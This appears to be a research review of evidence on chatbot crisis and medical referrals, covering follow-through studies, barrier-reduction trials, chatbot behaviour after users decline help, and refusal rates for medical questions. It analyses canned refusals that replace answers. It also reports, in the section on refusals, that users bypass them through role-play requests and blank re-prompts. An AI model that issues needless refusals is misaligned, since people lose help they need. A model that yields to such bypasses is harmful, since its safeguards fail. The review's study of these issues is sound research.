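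Unpredictability alone doesn't justify a referral, though, because users can misread a referral as easily as any other reply. The argument also depends on a substantive reply being able to do much more harm than a referral, which is plausible when someone may be about to die but hard to believe about a remark on ageing. The professionals were also comparing the chatbot with a clinician in the room who can observe the person's mood, and many users have no such clinician available when they turn to a chatbot. A clinician who overrides a client's wishes is usually still there afterwards to deal with the client's anger, while a user who gets a canned referral is left alone with it.

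Users and professionals largely agreed on what a better referral would look like. Both groups described a role for chatbots as first aid or triage before human care, and both wanted referrals that fit the person's location and circumstances. One therapist suggested naming two services, 988 and a text line, and asking which the user would be more likely to use. She compared this to harm reduction, where workers engage people in making a choice, and said that reminding people they can choose is powerful in itself.

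## Do people in crisis follow a referral, and what makes it more likely?

In the studies that have measured this, most people don't follow a referral shown on a screen. When a trained counsellor makes the referral, usually between a third and a half of those who answer a follow-up survey say they acted on it. Part of that gap exists because people talking to a counsellor have already asked another person for help. One randomised trial found that asking people why they won't call, and responding to their reasons, increased their use of crisis services, but another found no such effect.

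### What people did after talking to a chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from 53 people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues about using a chatbot in a crisis. None reported contacting a crisis line afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. But 60% took some constructive step: 22% tried a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or peer. Another 16% went to sleep, including one person who had become frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". Another respondent described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that had calmed them enough to wait and call their regular therapist in the morning.

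The true rate of calling is probably not zero. The researchers didn't collect transcripts, so it is unclear how many of the 53 received a referral. Many were dealing with problems such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. The sample was also small. If one chatbot user in twenty called a crisis line, a group of 53 would still contain no callers about 7% of the time. If half of all suicidal users called, a group of four would contain none about 6% of the time. High follow-through therefore seems unlikely among distressed users in general, but the survey provides almost no evidence either way about suicidal ones.

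The respondents were also self-selected. They found the survey through the website or newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and described the one occasion they remembered best. Over half had never tried a crisis line, and 79% were satisfied with the chatbot. Anyone whose crisis ended in death couldn't take part. The 60% may well be too high for chatbot users in general, and some of the people in that 60% would have seen their therapist anyway.

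Even so, the accounts suggest that counting calls to crisis lines misses much of what a reply can do. About 38% of respondents reached a professional or someone they knew without going through a crisis line. The 22% who tried a coping skill got the idea from the chatbot, and a reply with only a phone number couldn't have given it to them.

### Notices on search pages

Since about 2010, search engines have shown crisis-line notices to people who search about suicide. These are canned referrals that give everyone in a country the same number. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed ten months of searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, while Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the researchers could compare places and search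 engines with and without them. They found no significant difference in later searches about suicide. Of the people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% searched about suicide again, compared with 40.1% of those who didn't click.

Searches don't show whether someone called, though. The notice prints the number, so a person can dial it without clicking, and someone who has had a good conversation with a counsellor may still search again the next day. Some of the searchers probably weren't in danger. The one factor associated with more searches for suicide prevention was a results page with a larger share of sites discouraging suicide. That is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the content around the phone number matters too.

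In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) counted calls from an advertisement for the American national hotline, which they ran for 16 days in 2019 on searches for suicide-related terms. Google showed it 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed, equal to 0.61% of views or 15.2% of clicks. Neither figure measures how often people in crisis follow a referral. The first is too low because one person could see the advertisement several times, and the second is too high because people who clicked had already shown some interest. Google's own notice was probably on many of the same pages, so some callers may have skipped it and used the advertisement. The researchers also cite American reports that search notices had in some cases increased calls to the hotline by 10%.

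A referral that few people follow can still produce many calls if enough people see it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (cited in Ajmani et al.). With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If 0.61% of them called a crisis line, there would be about 7,300 extra callers a week, which is a good reason to include the line's number. The other 1.19 million would have only the rest of the reply to help them.

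### Referrals from a person

The best-known figure for referrals made by people comes from Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*. They interviewed 654 callers to the American lifeline about two weeks after the call. Of these, 376 had been suicidal and 278 had been in some other crisis. According to *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a review of 33 studies by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), 41.9% had followed through with a referral to health care. Among those referred to a mental health service, about half had followed through.

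Whether callers used the mental health referral was closely related to their access to care and had little to do with how depressed or suicidal they were. Of callers with health insurance, 59.6% used the referral, compared with 35.6% of those without. Of callers already in treatment, 76.7% used it, compared with 26.1% of the rest. A chatbot user who has no therapist and no insurance resembles the callers who were less likely to use the referral.

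In another study in the review, 33.2% of 392 callers with a mental health referral had made or kept an appointment about two weeks later. A third study linked the call records of 13,444 American veterans to their medical files. Within seven days, 91% of those who had used the veterans' health system before came in for care, as did 71% of those who hadn't. These are by far the highest figures, and they don't rely on callers' memories. But the crisis line and the clinics belong to the same system, and nine in ten of these callers were already patients, some of whom would have had an appointment that week anyway.

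In Germany, people under 25 can message trained volunteers on krisenchat. Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, surveyed 247 users whose counsellor had recommended further help. Four weeks later, 120 (48.6%) had contacted the recommended person or service, and 87 had had an appointment or a talk, or had arranged one. Counsellors often recommended a psychotherapist or a school psychologist, but they referred a fifth of users to their parents. Talking to a parent may be easier than calling a clinic, though it may be much harder in an unhappy home.

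The krisenchat figure is probably somewhat too high. The service invited 539 users to the follow-up survey, and if nobody outside the 247 acted on the advice, the rate would fall to 22%. The study also left out young people whom the staff considered at risk of abuse or neglect. Users who acted on the advice had rated the original chat no more helpful than the others did, which is another reason not to treat ratings as a measure of protection. They reported more confidence in their ability to solve problems, but the researchers measured that confidence after the four weeks, so making contact may have raised it.

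A krisenchat counsellor also does more than most chatbots before making a referral. In an example from Baldofski and colleagues, a 20-year-old who lives with violent parents starts by mentioning an argument with her father. The counsellor finds out what is happening, asks what help she wants and where she lives, explains her rights, looks up a local women's organisation and agrees with her on how to contact it. This care plausibly makes people more likely to follow a referral, but the study had no comparison group that received only a phone number.

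The rates differ in what they count as well as whom they count:

| Source | Denominator | What counted | Result | Why it isn't directly comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmani and colleagues | 53 people who had used a chatbot in a crisis | Contacting a crisis line | 0% | Unclear how many received a referral; only four described active suicidal thoughts |
| Cheng and Yom-Tov | People who searched about suicide | Searching about suicide again | 38.6% after clicking the notice, 40.1% without | Searches, not calls |
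| Onie and colleagues | 16,505 views of an advertisement | Calling the hotline | 0.61% | Views, not people |
| Onie and colleagues | 664 clicks on the same advertisement | Calling the hotline | 15.2% | Leaves out everyone who ignored the advertisement |
| Gould and colleagues | 654 crisis-line callers | Using the recommended care | 41.9% | They had already called a crisis line; the referral was to further care |
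| Callers in Hoffberg and colleagues | 392 callers with a mental health referral | Making or keeping an appointment | 33.2% | Only about half of all callers took part in the follow-up |
| Veterans in Hoffberg and colleagues | 13,444 callers | Visiting a clinic within seven days | 71% of new patients, 91% of earlier ones | One health system runs both the line and the clinics |
| Baldofski and colleagues | 247 young people | Contacting the recommended person or service | 48.6% | Parents and school staff count; many users didn't answer |

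A chatbot that refers someone to 988 is asking them to make first contact with a stranger, while the callers in these studies had already done that and were being asked to take the next step. The 40% to 50% range therefore poorly predicts how many people will follow a chatbot's referral, and is more likely an upper limit than an average.

### Why people don't call

In three studies of automated tools, researchers asked people directly why they might not follow a referral. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) took place on Koko, an app where users help each other look at upsetting situations differently. Among users who said they were unlikely to try the crisis services shown on the screen, 53% said they just wanted to chat, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts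 were too intense. About 20% didn't trust professionals, and 14% had no phone.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, asked people what kept them from contacting 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. All of them had scored as having severe suicidal thoughts on a self-test on the helpline's website. The most common reason, given by 27%, was that they thought their problems weren't serious enough. Others thought the helpline couldn't help or were scared to talk about their feelings.

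The third tool, ResourceBot, sent messages to the phones of American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) asked participants an hour later why they hadn't used a crisis service. Participants said they didn't think it would help in 46% of answers, that they had handled things alone in 42%, and that it was too much time and effort in 20%.

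Some of these reasons rest on mistakes that a chatbot could correct. For example, a person with severe suicidal thoughts who believes the problem isn't serious enough for a suicide helpline misunderstands what the helpline is for. But someone who wants to chat isn't making a mistake, and repeating the phone number doesn't give them the company or conversation they want.

The fear of the police is partly justified. Koko told worried users that calls lead to emergency rescues in less than 1% of cases. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, in which emergency services became involved without the caller's cooperation about a quarter of the time. Both figures can be right, because most callers aren't at imminent risk, but the 1% figure would falsely reassure a user who is. It would be more honest to say that rescues without the caller's cooperation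 are rare overall and happen mainly when a counsellor believes someone is about to die and can't agree on another plan with them. That might persuade fewer people to call, but it would give the woman who told Tang and colleagues she feared an unnecessary police visit a more accurate idea of her risk.

People also have some reason to doubt that a call would help. A third of the ResourceBot participants had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average. Observers who listened in on 1,431 American crisis calls in 2003 and 2004 judged that 15.6% fell below minimum standards. But in a later study of ten Californian hotlines, callers' distress fell by an average of 43% during the call. Hoffberg and colleagues still rate the overall evidence for crisis lines as weak, mostly because few studies had a comparison group. A referral fitted to someone who has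 called before and found it useless would have to offer something else, or a reason to expect a different experience.

Suicidal thinking may itself make people less willing to seek help, which psychologists call help negation. Jaroszewski and colleagues propose that suicidal thoughts and the distress that comes with them strengthen the habit of avoidance, distort a person's judgment and make it harder to recall what has helped before. The person then decides that avoiding others is the solution. If they are right, canned referrals are least effective for the people who most need them.

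The studies only partly support this. Severity didn't predict who used the link in the Dutch trial, and risk level was unrelated to how likely Koko users said they were to seek help. But both studies compared only people who were already in serious trouble. People who avoid help also tend to avoid surveys, and Koko's high-risk users were slightly more likely to ignore the follow-up. A second advertising campaign by Onie and colleagues, in Australia in 2022, reached a wider range of people. Those who typed explicitly suicidal phrases clicked on 3.5% of the advertisements they saw, compared with 5.1% for people who typed phrases about things like loneliness or debt. This is consistent with help negation, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

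### Does it help to answer the reasons?

A barrier reduction intervention is a short exchange about why someone won't use a service, including a response to the reason they give. Chatbots rarely do this, but it would be easy to add. Two randomised trials have tested it with simpler software.

On Koko, a machine-learning system backed by human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of services. The 805 in the control group saw only the list. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to use it. The 22% who answered "very likely" carried on as usual, and the rest got a menu of common worries, each with a short reply. Typically about eleven hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

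Among users who answered, 48.9% of the intervention group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. The difference is about nine percentage points, which the researchers report as a 23% increase. But only 41.3% of users answered. If none of the others had used a crisis service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, a gain of about four points. The intervention would then have led to one more person using a crisis service for every 23 people assigned to it.

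Even the lower rates may be too high, because they rely on users' own reports. Only about 5% of respondents in either group said they had tried a suicide hotline. Between 14% and 19% named a text line, and many who said they had tried a service didn't say which. Of the users who had said that the system flagged them by mistake, 41% later reported using a crisis service. The researchers suggest that some of them had denied a real crisis. Users may also have counted opening a link as trying a service, which would inflate both groups' rates but wouldn't by itself explain the difference between them.

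In the Dutch trial, Van der Burgt and colleagues randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts to two groups, and 772 finished. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the website's general advice, while the intervention group read a message responding to the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, each person could press a button to leave or one for the helpline. In the intervention group, 33.1% pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The intervention group said they were more likely to call later, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

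Stated intentions only loosely predict behaviour. On Koko, 69% of those who said they were very likely to use a service later reported doing so, compared with 43% of those who said they weren't likely to. A small rise in stated likelihood might therefore lead to a few more calls, but nobody could check because the Dutch helpline was anonymous.

The control groups probably explain part of the disagreement. Koko's controls saw only a list, while the Dutch controls had also considered why they didn't want to call. If considering that question itself encourages people to call, both Dutch groups had that encouragement, and the trial could detect only the extra effect of the tailored message. Koko's researchers acknowledge that simply asking users how likely they were to seek help may have had an effect. They found no sign that the choice or number of worries a user read about mattered.

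Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch website's self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, 22% of everyone randomised pressed the helpline button, counting dropouts as a "no", even though the researchers had excluded people who were already very likely to call. The comparison isn't fair, because people who volunteer for a study may be more cooperative than other visitors. Still, it also suggests that a direct question followed by a plain choice between two buttons may do more to move people toward the helpline than the wording of the message in between.

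The trials also dealt with different reasons. Koko's messages addressed worries that a few facts could settle, such as fear of the police. Its researchers left out the belief that one isn't in real danger, because they couldn't know whether it was mistaken and didn't want to seem dismissive. In the Netherlands, a closely related belief, that one's problems aren't serious enough, was the most common reason. The trials also measured different outcomes. Koko's users had hours to try any of several services, while the Dutch trial recorded a single, immediate click.

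Chance could also explain why the two trials disagree. Koko's result is compatible with a true increase as small as 3%, and the Dutch result with one as large as about 12%. An increase of 5% or 10% would fit both.

The ResourceBot study gives reason not to expect more, because it shows that people can read a referral and respond to it without acting on it. Coppersmith and colleagues adapted Koko's intervention for 74 adults who answered several short surveys a day for two weeks. The tool was sent automatically when a participant's answers showed some suicidal intent, which happened 221 times among 36 people. Participants opened and answered it 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service in the survey an hour later. The study had no control group, an hour is a short time, and the threshold for sending the tool was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Many participants also already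 had a poor opinion of crisis lines.

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on social media, where many platforms automatically show a hotline to young people who search or post about suicide. The trial was randomised and used a single-session intervention, a self-contained exercise completed in one sitting. Coppersmith and colleagues cite one trial besides the original Koko study in which a brief automated intervention increased reported use of crisis services. The approach therefore has some support from more than one study, though the evidence still relies on self-reports. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, is an author of both the Koko and the social media trials, so a test by a team unconnected to the company would add more than another from the same group.

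### Connecting people directly

A warm handoff connects the user to a human helper instead of giving contact details. In the invented example at the start of this report, half of the people who accepted a referral never made contact, and 113 out of 1,000 ended up with adequate help. A handoff that connected everyone who accepted would double that to about 227, but it wouldn't help the people who declined.

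One-tap calling is a weaker version, in which the user presses a button instead of copying a number. The Dutch trial suggests this has limits, since about two thirds of the people who finished chose to leave even though the helpline was one click away. In the ResourceBot study, time and effort came up less than half as often as the belief that the service wouldn't help. Effort matters to some people, and one of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort". But most objections people give are about what will happen once they are connected.

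The button may also need to open a text conversation instead of a phone call. When ResourceBot asked participants which they preferred, they chose text 81 times and phone 19 times. Among Koko users who named the service they had used, more than three times as many named the text line as named a suicide hotline. Texting may appeal to people who are afraid to speak or can't risk being overheard. Offering both and asking which the user prefers, as the therapist in Tang's study suggested, would at least avoid losing people who would text but never call.

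The veterans' figures are the closest thing here to evidence on an organised handoff, because responders could refer callers to suicide prevention coordinators within the same health system. Hoffberg and colleagues suggest that crisis lines elsewhere could stay in touch with callers until they are in treatment. Callers would have to identify themselves, though, and many use crisis lines because they can stay anonymous. Some people also avoid calling because they fear losing control, and a chatbot that transferred them without asking would confirm that fear. A sensible handoff would name the service, explain what it does with personal information and get the user's agreement before transferring them.

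OpenAI has tried relying on someone other than the user to make contact instead. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 7, 2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver. If automated systems and trained reviewers find a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can alert that person by email, text message, WhatsApp or the app. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches feature to alert trusted contact* reports that the short alert mentions a possible emotional crisis and encourages the contact to check in, without sharing any of the conversation.

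The design has an advantage over a phone number. The user decides in advance, perhaps on a good day, so help negation has less chance to interfere, and someone else has to act during the crisis. But it protects only people who have signed up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported in September that the setup might be difficult for someone already in crisis. ChatGPT could suggest the feature earlier, for example when a user first mentions feeling low, and help them set it up.

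A trusted contact also has to be someone the user can trust at that moment. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 40% of the crises began with a painful event in a relationship. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Alerting him could have made things worse, so a text line staffed by strangers would probably have been the better referral.

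## What happens in the conversation after the first referral?

General-purpose chatbots now almost always give a referral when someone tells them plainly about suicidal thoughts. Their responses differ greatly when the person rejects the referral, and researchers have tested this only with simulated users. The evidence on real users comes mainly from chat logs of people who weren't in a crisis. In those logs, refusals by about half of the models made people more likely to leave, and most of those who stayed asked for the same thing again.

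### The first reply has changed

*The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI tools between February and May 2024 by entering ten suicide-related queries into each, three times. Of the 150 replies, 24% gave a crisis-line number. Most of those came from Google's Gemini, which gave a number in 29 of its 30 replies, though only six had an empathic tone. ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-4 gave no number in a combined 90 replies. ChatGPT typically wrote that it couldn't provide the help the user needed and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted person. Across all five tools, only 11% of replies asked the user a follow-up question.

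In Nepal and colleagues' September 2026 test, the first reply included a referral in 99.7% of conversations. Nearly all of those referrals were to a named service, and 72.6% of first replies also included a question about the user's safety.

The prompts differed, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Van Meter's team used phrases that people type into a search box. Six of the ten were about means of suicide, and one was just the word "suicide". Nepal's team used first-person statements such as "I have thought about killing myself", which are easier to recognise as a disclosure. But failure to recognise distress probably doesn't explain the low 2024 figure, because ChatGPT's replies were supportive in 29 of 30 cases and still contained no phone number. Much of the improvement is therefore likely to be real, at least for OpenAI's models.

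### When the user says no

Most people don't follow a referral they see on a screen, so a realistic test has to include someone who turns it down. Nepal and colleagues opened each conversation with one of 15 statements at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intent to act. Once the chatbot gave a referral, the scripted user declined it, first with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied. The researchers ran every opening ten times on each of 17 chatbots, for a total of 2,550 conversations.

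Persistence here means the number of times the user could decline and the chatbot would still recommend outside help. On a scale from 0 to 10, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, at 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 0.01. Nearly half of the chatbots (eight of 17) dropped the referral after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended outside help after the tenth "no".

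Referrals could stop abruptly. When one scripted user disclosed thoughts of suicide, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis-line numbers for two countries and a website for finding help elsewhere. After the user's first "no", it wrote "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and checked whether the user was safe, but gave no referral.

A chatbot with a low score may still have returned to the referral later, because the count stopped at the first reply without one. A counsellor who listened for a few minutes before raising the referral again would also score zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest persistence of all, yet it brought the referral back in 76% of conversations after the change of subject. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots. The middle three columns give shares of the replies that followed a "no", and the other two give shares of conversations.

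| Chatbot | Still referring after the tenth "no" | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Asked what was stopping the user | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 79.9% | 96.7% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
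| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept pointing to human help throughout and acknowledged its own limits in 90.2% of these replies. But it rarely asked about safety, so it usually wouldn't have learned whether the danger had grown. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time, though in most replies it also presented itself as the user's source of support. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped mentioning the referral sooner presented themselves this way more often. Suicide prevention courses for laypeople teach them to connect the person with help instead of becoming the main support themselves. In one scripted line, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one they can talk to, and a real person who felt that way might take a warm reply as confirmation.

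Neither approach has been shown to be safer. A person whom the chatbot keeps urging to get help might become less reluctant, or might leave the conversation. If the chatbot accepts the "no", the person might keep talking through the worst hour, but might also do that instead of making the call they needed to make. Nepal and colleagues point out that researchers haven't tested which kind of continued engagement leads people to seek help. A chatbot also doesn't have to choose only one approach. GPT-5.6 Luna sustained 8.17 refusals of help on average and still asked about safety in nearly every reply.

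The chatbots rarely tried the approach that the barrier reduction trials tested. They asked what was keeping the user from getting help in only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help. The script gave them openings to ask. In the third refusal of help, for example, the user objects that talking to someone else won't fix the problem, which is close to the reason ResourceBot's participants gave most often. In some replies, the chatbots guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for instance by mentioning that a service was free and confidential, but this does little for a person who is worried about something else.

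Chatbots were somewhat more persistent when users described greater danger, but persistence depended much more on which chatbot the person was using. Chatbots kept referring users to help through an average of 4.27 refusals when users stated an intent to act, compared with 3.01 when they expressed a passive wish to be dead. After the change of subject, chatbots returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations with the first group and 40.0% with the second.

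In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version persisted less than the older one. Average persistence dropped by about half in the two OpenAI lines. Gemini Flash fell slightly from near the maximum, and the two Claude lines started near the minimum. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. After the change of subject, however, Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the referral more often than Opus 5 (76.0% against 58.7%), while GPT-6 Luna did so much less often than GPT-5.6 Luna (54.7% against 89.3%).

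### What a scripted user can't show

The scripted user carried on politely whatever happened, but real people might close the app after the third hotline number, lose their temper, explain themselves or give in. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how repeating a refusal word for word creates a dead end, where the user either escalates or stops. The script could not reveal such dead ends. The paper recommends that chatbots acknowledge the person's point of view and offer a next step.

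The wording of the script probably affected the results too. When the simulated user first says no, they also ask the chatbot to keep talking, which invites a reply like "I'm here", and a chatbot that left out the referral in that one reply scored zero. A user who first said "I'm afraid they'll send the police" might have received a different reply. The simulated users also had no age, history or circumstances. Nepal and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so the same model could behave differently in an app. A language model coded the content of the replies. Its coding matched a human rater's on 90.9% of judgments, but the check covered only 100 replies and one rater.

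For Judd, Vaz and colleagues' *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026), 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in July 2025 conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The clinicians put each disclosure in their own words and rated the model's 829 replies.

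The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. It named a specific service in 41% of replies but invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14%. These invitations became rarer as the conversation continued. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation at the seventh message was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance at the first. Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and warn that someone who has just confided in a chatbot may feel dismissed or abandoned. However, the model acknowledged the risk more often as the disclosures accumulated.

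Since every message added one risk factor, the amount of risk and the length of the conversation rose together. The model may have been reacting to the danger, or it may issue fewer invitations in any long conversation. A comparison with seven messages about an ordinary subject would have helped to separate these explanations. The result also comes from only one model, OLMo-2-32b, whereas most of the chatbots in Nepal's test offered to continue in at least 82.5% of their replies after the user had declined help. The exceptions were the three most persistent chatbots, two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.7, which instead repeated the referral to users who were asking to keep talking.

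### What real users do after a refusal

Comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in how language models write, which means the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. For example, one user sent GPT-4 Turbo the same yes-or-no question about building a Second World War game twice in a month, and left when the model refused but continued when it answered. Comparing many near-identical prompts comes close to an experiment in which chance decides who gets refused.

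Kireyev applied the method to two large public collections of chat logs from 2023 to 2025. Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, were big enough for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changed the estimates a lot for some models. With Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but after adjustment the estimated effect of the refusal was only 3 points, and the true effect could have been zero.

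Shorter refusals seem to drive more people away. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, terse refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and longer ones to a drop of 9.6. This fits the experiments in which participants rated bare refusals worst, though the method doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

Users who stayed after a refusal mostly kept trying to get an answer. Excluding blank messages, 58% of follow-ups repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal, for instance by asking the model to play a character without rules. Only 6.5% of follow-ups to an answered prompt used such tactics. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused.

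Rephrasing a refused question can be legitimate. A tenant who is refused an answer about her eviction notice might ask how such notices usually work and get a useful explanation, losing only a minute. But this works best for people who know that a chatbot's refusal often depends on wording. Someone who takes the first refusal as final gets no explanation, so refusing may mainly stop inexperienced users.

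We can learn little from these logs about the people this question concerns most. Kireyev included only prompts that an automated moderation system scored above minimal risk, so an ordinary question about an eviction notice or a pension would almost certainly have been left out. Some prompts may have come from people in distress, but there is no separate estimate for them. Many users of the two sites were enthusiasts and testers. The measure also covers only whether a person sent one more message, not whether they came back the next day.

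Leaving the chat isn't necessarily a bad outcome. A tenant who closes it and phones legal aid has followed the referral, but her chat log looks the same as that of a tenant who gave up. The log would also look the same for the respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey who got tired of hearing about helplines and went to sleep. The researchers consider going to sleep worse than taking a constructive step, but still a sign that the person had moved away from a harmful one.

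Abandoned conversations are somewhat easier to identify on human crisis services than on chatbots. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) studied conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American service where counsellors follow a standard procedure when a texter stops responding. The researchers could therefore look for closing messages with phrases such as "haven't heard from you". People routinely leave a chatbot without saying goodbye, often because they have got what they wanted, so researchers can infer much less from their silence.

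### Going somewhere else

There is even less evidence about whether people switch to another chatbot. Several people have described doing so after refusals or new guardrails, but their accounts don't show how common this is. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes on the comparison site LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena) to model statistically which chatbots people prefer for safe and risky prompts. Their results suggest that strict moderation by the leading companies lets weaker open-source models compete for the risky prompts. But they estimated market shares from preferences, and nobody in the data had to switch products.

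Pasch's analysis of the same site, in which ethical refusals won only 8% of comparisons, has a similar limit. Pasch removed every conversation with more than one turn, about 14% of the total, to keep the votes easy to interpret. Those conversations could have shown people rephrasing a request or trying to persuade the model to answer. The analysis is still useful to anyone who wants to keep users from leaving, because replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers at 36%. The prompts weren't the same, so the two-point difference means little, but there is no sign that users objected to a caveat when the reply also tried to help.

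Whether switching harms people depends on where they go and how well they can judge what they find. Nahar and colleagues measured how strongly each participant wanted definite answers. Those who wanted them most gave lower ratings to systems that refused and were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. If the same people are more likely to look elsewhere after a refusal, which the experiment didn't test, refusals may send away the users most easily misled by a confident wrong answer.

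No published study seems to have counted how many people leave the conversation when a chatbot refers them elsewhere after they disclose suicidal thoughts or ask about an illness, an eviction or a debt. No one appears to have followed refused users to find out whether they reached a professional, opened another chatbot or stopped looking for help.

Without such figures, it is hard to say how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. Suppose 1,000 people have declined one, and repeating it leads 20 of them to get help but drives away 100 who would otherwise have kept talking, a loss within the range Kireyev found for refusals. Repeating it is then worthwhile only if the help does each of the 20 more than five times as much good as the rest of the conversation would have done each of the 100. That could easily be true for people close to acting on suicidal thoughts, but it probably isn't for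 people who wanted to talk through a bad week.

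## Does "see a doctor" protect people with medical questions?

Telling people to see a doctor protects them when it adds something they didn't know, such as that they need care tonight, but much less when it replaces an answer. The leading chatbots now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions, so the harder problem is sending the right people to a doctor soon enough and getting them to go.

### One headache, three referrals

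If a man tells a chatbot at eleven at night that he has a terrible headache and asks what to do, the chatbot might tell him to see a doctor for any of three different reasons.

One is urgent triage, sorting people by how quickly they need care. The chatbot asks how the headache began, and he says that it reached its worst within a minute and that his neck feels stiff. The chatbot tells him these can be signs of bleeding around the brain and that he should go to an emergency department now. Here the referral answers his question, and a paragraph about painkillers would only delay him.

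Another is routine caution. If the headache built up slowly over a long day at a screen, and he has had many like it, the chatbot might explain that a tension headache is likely and suggest rest and an ordinary painkiller. It would also tell him to see a doctor if the headaches become more frequent, and list the signs of an emergency. Most of the value is in the explanation, and the referral is a safeguard in case the explanation is wrong.

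The chatbot might also give a canned referral instead of an answer, such as "I can't give medical advice. Please see a doctor." He would get the same reply whichever headache he had. If it was a bleed, he might book an appointment for next week. If it was a tension headache, he might pay for a visit he didn't need, or lie awake worrying.

### How often chatbots refuse medical questions

Chatbots now seem to rarely say "see a doctor" instead of answering an ordinary medical question. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counted a reply as a refusal only if the model openly declined and gave no substantive information. GPT-5.4 refused in two of 3,600 replies and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The older GPT-4o refused 16 times, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu.

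That count would miss a reply that only told the user to see a doctor without openly declining. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used a broader definition of refusal that included replies with only general safety advice. A language model checked 1,600 sampled answers to medical questions and found no refusals, even when the question was potentially hazardous. However, the models were asked to answer in a set format, which may have made refusals less likely.

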